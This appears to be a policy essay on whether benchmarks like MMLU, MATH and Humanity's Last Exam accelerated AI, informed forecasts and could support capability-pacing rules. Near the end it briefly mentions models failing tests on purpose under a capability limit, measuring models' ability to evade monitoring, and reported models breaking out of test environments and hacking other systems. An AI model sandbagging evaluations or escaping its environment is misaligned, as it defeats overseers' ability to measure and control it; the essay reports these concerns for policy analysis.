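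Benchmarks can also delay good ideas. Researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) recalled that DARPA's demand for good scores in the 2000s left little money for methods that did not work immediately. Some blamed that demand for the neglect of neural networks until 2011. Koch and Peterson also think benchmarks narrowed the field. According to the summary in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), they argue that accuracy tests favor deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with scale, over other approaches. This is little reassurance to someone worried about fast progress, because deep learning produced today's most capable models.

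This history is good evidence that the practice of benchmarking sped up AI, but much weaker evidence about the effect of adding one more benchmark to a field that already had dozens. The speech contests changed how researchers settled arguments. By 2020 language researchers were already used to competing over scores, and MMLU gave them a new set of questions to compete on.

Wei counts MMLU and MATH among the most successful benchmarks of recent years and says that a key job of a team leader is "to dictate what eval [evaluation] to optimize". But he also gives reasons to doubt that benchmarks create interest by themselves. His own benchmark of microscope images of tissue got only about 40 citations, almost all from specialists. He thinks many people took up AI for programming after OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot showed what it could do. Mathematics was already a natural goal for AI researchers,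 so MATH probably drew more of them to the subject without being the reason they cared about it.

The AI researcher Shunyu Yao expects the choice of test to matter even more in future. In his 2025 essay *The Second Half*, he argues that one training recipe can now handle tasks as different as programming, Olympiad mathematics and creative writing. The recipe combines language models, reasoning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Yao concludes that researchers should put more effort into defining problems and that "evaluation becomes more important than training".

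If Yao is right, a new test with automatic scoring may both reveal a weakness and give developers a task to which they can apply the recipe almost at once. The rapid rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam is consistent with this, but scores would have risen the same way if models were improving generally and the exam had no influence on them. Yao's argument gives more cause for concern about tests of long, practical work, such as running experiments, than about exams with short answers.

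### Publicity and money

Companies like to announce new models with a record on a famous test. xAI, which Hendrycks had advised, used his exam this way to advertise Grok 4. In July 2025, the company said that the new model had the highest score so far, 44.4%, as Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* reported. This version had access to tools, so the figure is not comparable with the scores listed earlier.

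Such announcements could speed up AI by attracting customers and investors, whose money pays for chips and staff. One commenter in the forum debates saw this as a problem for people who build hard tests to convince doubters that AI is advancing quickly, because doubters with money may invest once they are convinced. The same result could lead a senator to back regulation and a pension fund to buy shares in AI companies.

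Companies advertise their benchmark scores, but it is hard to show that the scores bring in money. A company with a strong model can also impress investors with demonstrations, sales and results on other tests. Benchmarks also seem to be losing their value as advertising. In *Lecture 12* (2026), Lambert notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week in February with only tiny differences on the main benchmarks. Users could not tell from those differences which model to choose, and they learned more by working with both.

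### Would the progress have come anyway?

Even a benchmark that helped developers a great deal may have sped up AI progress only a little if a similar one was about to appear. GSM8K came out in the same year as MATH, and Lewkowycz and colleagues mention another dataset of advanced mathematics from 2021. Hendrycks says MMLU took about a month of copying questions from the internet, so other researchers could easily have made something like it.

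Suppose, for illustration, that MATH made research on mathematical reasoning 5% faster, and that an equally good test would otherwise have appeared a year later. MATH would then have brought progress in that area forward by 5% of a year, or about 18 days. If it made research 30% faster, the gain would be nearly four months. To argue that MATH sped up progress substantially, a critic would have to show that it had a large effect on research or that a replacement would have taken a long time to appear. The Minerva results suggest that a replacement would have had to be much harder than GSM8K.

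Hendrycks has offered a different reason to think that benchmarks matter little. In the 2024 interview he said that compute is, roughly speaking, the main driver of progress. His team had compared open-weight models and found a correlation of about 95% between training compute and benchmark performance. Different training recipes did not seem to make much difference. If so, a test that helps researchers find better recipes cannot speed up progress much.

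This correlation is not enough to support the whole argument. Developers copy one another's methods, so models can differ mainly in compute even if better methods have improved all of them. Hendrycks's own remark about mathematics counts against the argument, since he was describing a skill that improved through better data at a time when, he said, models had not become substantially larger. Even if compute matters most, benchmarks could still speed up AI by helping companies raise money for chips.

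No study appears to isolate the effect of any benchmark on the pace of AI progress. Koch and Peterson come closest with a history of the field based on interviews, archives and publication data, but they do not estimate how much slower progress would have been without a particular benchmark. A proper estimate would need something like two similar research areas with equal access to compute and equal commercial interest, only one of which received a good benchmark. Such pairs are hard to find because people tend to build benchmarks where they already expect progress.

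## How measurement can help forecasting and regulation

Defenders of capability benchmarks say the benchmarks help people prepare for AI. They argue that forecasters check published scores against their predictions and change their minds if they were wrong, and that governments or companies then make better decisions. MMLU and MATH did expose large forecasting errors, but decisions that resulted are harder to find.

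### The 2021 forecasting contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a UC Berkeley professor and a co-author of both MMLU and MATH, commissioned a contest in 2021 to see how well people could predict AI progress. Contestants on the forecasting platform Hypermind estimated the best score any model would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt chose MMLU, MATH, a video recognition test and a robustness test, which measures how well an image classifier copes with small changes designed to fool it. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

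The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt found the 52% forecast surprisingly high. Google's Minerva then reached 50.3% in June 2022, close to the 2025 forecast about three years early.

The table compares the median forecasts with the results. The results for 2023 come from Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*. The forecasts for 2023 date from July 2022, after everyone had seen Minerva's score.

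| Test and date | Hypermind forecast | Steinhardt's forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 13% | none | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57% | none | 67.5% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 64.1% | 73% | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 82% | 86.4% |

The 2022 miss on MATH looks worse than it was because Google published Minerva in the last days of June, just before the deadline. If the paper had come out a week later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 13% would have looked too high. The 2025 forecast of 52% is a fairer test, and it was much too low because models passed that score two years before the deadline.

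The contest software, Hypermind, may also have contributed to the forecasting errors. In a comment on *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, one contestant complained that it limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. He thought this might explain why the MMLU result fell outside his range, but the MATH result would very probably have surprised him anyway.

Robustness improved more slowly than the forecasters expected. Steinhardt found the combination worrying because it suggested that AI's capabilities were improving faster than its safety. He could make that comparison only because the contest included capability benchmarks as well as a safety one.

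In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, held a larger tournament that also included questions about MMLU and MATH. Its 2025 check of the answers found that superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests, had given the actual results a probability of 9.3% for MATH and 7.2% for MMLU. AI experts did better, but still gave them probabilities of only 21.4% and 25%.

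Both groups also underestimated the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put it at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. The Olympiad is much older than MATH, so forecasters could have found some of their errors without any new benchmark. But it happens once a year, and gold medals are a poor measure of progress among models that are far from winning one.

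In January 2025, when the best score was under 10%, Humanity's Last Exam called it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of the year. Without tools, the leading models were still below 40% in late 2025 and passed 50% in 2026. xAI reported 50.7% in July 2025, but for a version of Grok 4 that used tools and several agents, and only on the text questions. Under the exam's usual conditions, the forecast was therefore too optimistic, though only by some months.

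### Did the errors change anyone's view?

Benchmark results changed Jacob Steinhardt's forecasts. After underestimating progress, he began publishing his predictions so that he could check them, as he recounts in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*. In July 2022 he spent an hour with his research group listing reasons why scores might rise, such as better ways of choosing among a model's answers, and he raised his MATH forecast to correct for his earlier underestimate. The 2023 results were at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both well within the range he expected.

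A benchmark can add detail to a general impression that AI is improving. Hendrycks's group could look at Minerva's mistakes, estimate that calculation errors lowered its score by about 15 points, and judge how easily someone could fix them. This also illustrates the critics' worry, because the same analysis can help developers find the easiest ways to raise a score.

One forecaster in the online discussion of the contest, however, advised against revising predictions about advanced AI much because of a few results. An earlier analysis had found weak evidence that the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, expected more AI progress than occurred.

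In July 2022, the median Metaculus forecast for June 2025 was 88% on MATH and 93% on MMLU. OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on MATH and 92% on MMLU in September 2024, so the forecasters were close on MMLU and again too low on MATH. Later forecasts on other tests were fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress?* compares survey forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast on FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. But forecasters expected only 62% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where models reached 82%.

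Forecasters may have learned from their early mistakes, or the survey may have been easier because it looked ahead about a year, while the Hypermind contest looked ahead up to four. But these people forecast as a hobby or a job, and there is little evidence that a missed MATH forecast changed the mind of a minister or a company director.

### Combining scores into one trend

Benchmarks saturate, so each one is useful to forecasters for only a few years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found a way to combine the short records from many benchmarks into one long record. The researchers were from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind, which paid for the study.

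They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that each score depends on three numbers:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

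GPT-4o has an estimated capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, GPT-4o would score 39% and GPT-5 would score 79%. In practice, the scores are known, and a computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all of them. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

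MMLU and the hardest level of MATH are among the 38 benchmarks, but Humanity's Last Exam is not. Only one other benchmark, GSM8K, dates from 2020 or 2021, so MMLU and MATH help link the easy language tests of the 2010s with the much harder tests that came later. But with so many benchmarks in the calculation, leaving out either one would probably change the result only a little.

To estimate algorithmic progress, meaning how much less computation developers need to reach the same capability, Ho and colleagues used a second equation:

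C = k ln F + b

F is the amount of computation used in training, k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, an average of 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family share a training recipe. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year's gain through computation alone would require multiplying F by e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six.

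Better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold each year, but the plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, because it was estimated from only three model families and Llama 3.1 gave a much lower value than the other two.

By this estimate, better methods account for roughly half of the leading models' total gain of about 0.55 capability units a year. If that is right, a benchmark that helps researchers choose methods could speed up AI more than it could if computation were the main driver of progress, as Hendrycks argues.

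The combined scores can also show whether progress is speeding up. Ho and colleagues found that the yearly gain nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units. In tests on simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling within three months. It also raised a false alarm 38% of the time when nothing had changed, so they recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation.

Anthropic built its own version of the method from internal and external tests and introduced it in the safety evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, according to a set of notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A passage quoted under *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 later scored about one point above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, within the margin of error. This is the clearest case of a company using benchmark scores in a safety assessment, but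 the credit belongs to a large collection of tests.

### Official uses of the three tests

Government bodies cite Hendrycks's benchmarks. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads with the backing of some 30 countries, used scores on Humanity's Last Exam in its October 2025 update to describe how fast models were improving. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro and other tests, including some for security flaws and political censorship.

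The scores are background information in these documents. They help officials describe the state of AI, and someone who reads that a model went from 8% to 25% in seven months may take the subject more seriously. But neither document makes any duty depend on a score.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so must meet extra safety duties, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European Commission may also consider benchmark results, among other criteria, when it classifies a model. But the Act doesn't name a benchmark or set a score that would trigger these duties automatically.

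Lawmakers also don't seem to need benchmarks as a reason to act. In November 2026 three members of the US Congress outlined the SAFE AI Act, a bill to regulate the most advanced models. None of them mentioned a benchmark when giving their reasons in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs cited models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems, and Don Beyer cited recent incidents and expert warnings.

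### Measuring AI in order to slow it down

Hendrycks argued in 2024 that limiting the pace of AI would require a way to measure it. This has become a practical matter because the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). CAISI could instead limit the inputs to development, which might mean computation. The bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

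Limiting capability growth requires a scale for measuring it, and the clause does not specify one. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested comparing models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen and involves no exam questions (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models better. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

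Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but thought loss was not enough because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Some of his figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined capability measure and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

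Kaplan also objected that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as good, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share the first concern. They say a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its high loss would make it look less capable than it is.

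Kaplan would therefore track three other things alongside loss: the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring overall capability gives benchmarks a role in regulation that loss cannot fill. Companies now want high scores to advertise, but a capability limit would make them want low ones, so a regulator would have to watch for models that fail tests on purpose.

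Tests like MMLU, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam could contribute to an overall score, but they would not help much with the other two measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their computing power and how well people oversee AI agents. Outsiders cannot learn any of this by testing a model. The debate over pacing is good evidence that governments will need some measure of capability, but it doesn't show that Hendrycks's tests have provided it.

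### Wrong answers and unreliable models

Before relying on Humanity's Last Exam, a regulator would need to know how many of its official answers are correct. In July 2025, Michael Skarlinski and colleagues at FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions using an AI agent that searches the scientific literature, and had human experts evaluate a sample. They estimated that published evidence directly contradicts 29% of the official answers to these questions, plus or minus about four percentage points.

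One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second, and chemists predict that it would be neither a gas nor inert.

The organizers' filter helps explain the errors, because a model that correctly answers a question with a faulty key is marked wrong, which helps the question pass. If 5% of the 70,000 submissions had faulty keys, all 3,500 could pass the filter, and they would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that did. Human reviewers then had to catch them, but they could skip a full check if it would take more than five minutes.

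The organizers responded with their own review, in which experts disputed about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health. The organizers estimated a rate of about 15% for the whole public exam. At that rate, a model that answered every question correctly would score around 85%, and a forecaster waiting for a score of 95% would never see it. FutureHouse's finding affects the overall score less than its headline suggests, because chemistry and biology make up only about 18% of the exam. Even if 29% of those answers are wrong, they account for about five percentage points of the total score.

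Correcting a benchmark's answer key would still not show how dependable a model is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google with 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into sets of four similar ones and gave them to 18 models several times.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and similar questions, their average fell to 85.8%. For the weakest models, the gap between what they could do at least once and what they could do every time was as large as 80 points. The difference between usual and consistent accuracy matters for rules about AI in hospitals, for example, because a model that usually reads a scan correctly may still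 be unsafe to use alone.

Kelly and colleagues also picked questions that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly, so their results exaggerate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved images. The study is more useful as a warning against treating a high exam score as proof of reliability than as an estimate of how unreliable models are.

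### What AI safety researchers thought in 2023

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, wanted to pay researchers to build better tests of what language models can do in the real world. She expected this to bring superhuman AI sooner, because the results could attract investment and help developers improve their models. But she thought the benefits would be greater. If advanced AI was close, the tests could convince people of it, and governments or companies could require stronger precautions as models reached certain levels of capability.

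Cotra worried that she might be the one optimist funding something that most of her colleagues considered harmful, so she sent a survey to 47 experienced people who worked full-time on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Thirty replied. Leaving aside whether the money could do more good elsewhere, 25 were positive or leaned positive about the plan, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. Their first reactions were less enthusiastic, with 16 liking the idea and 11 feeling torn.

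Several respondents attached conditions. Oliver Habryka, who leaned positive, said it depended on how much research on advanced AI agents the program would pay for. He thought a $5 million training run on a variety of games would be bad, but experiments under $1 million would probably be good. Another respondent was more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities, which are more clearly connected to safety and do less to advance AI in general. That distinction counts somewhat against MMLU and MATH.

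The survey has obvious weaknesses as evidence. One critic objected that an independent party should have run it, since Cotra chose the recipients, had a lot of influence over funding in their field and told them at the start that she wanted to launch the program. The replies were not anonymous, so people who hoped for a grant had a reason to be polite, and 17 of the 47 recipients did not reply. The survey also asked about new tests of AI agents, not about Hendrycks's exams, so it shows only that many safety researchers accepted the general trade-off.

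Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that the world probably needs to see what AI can do. But he feared that tests would give a false sense of security, and he did not think anyone had a workable plan for what to do when they revealed a dangerous capability. He would rather have seen the effort go into hard limits on AI, perhaps with tests to enforce them. Pachocki's proposal and the SAFE AI Act are plans of roughly that kind, but neither was in force as of early December 2026.
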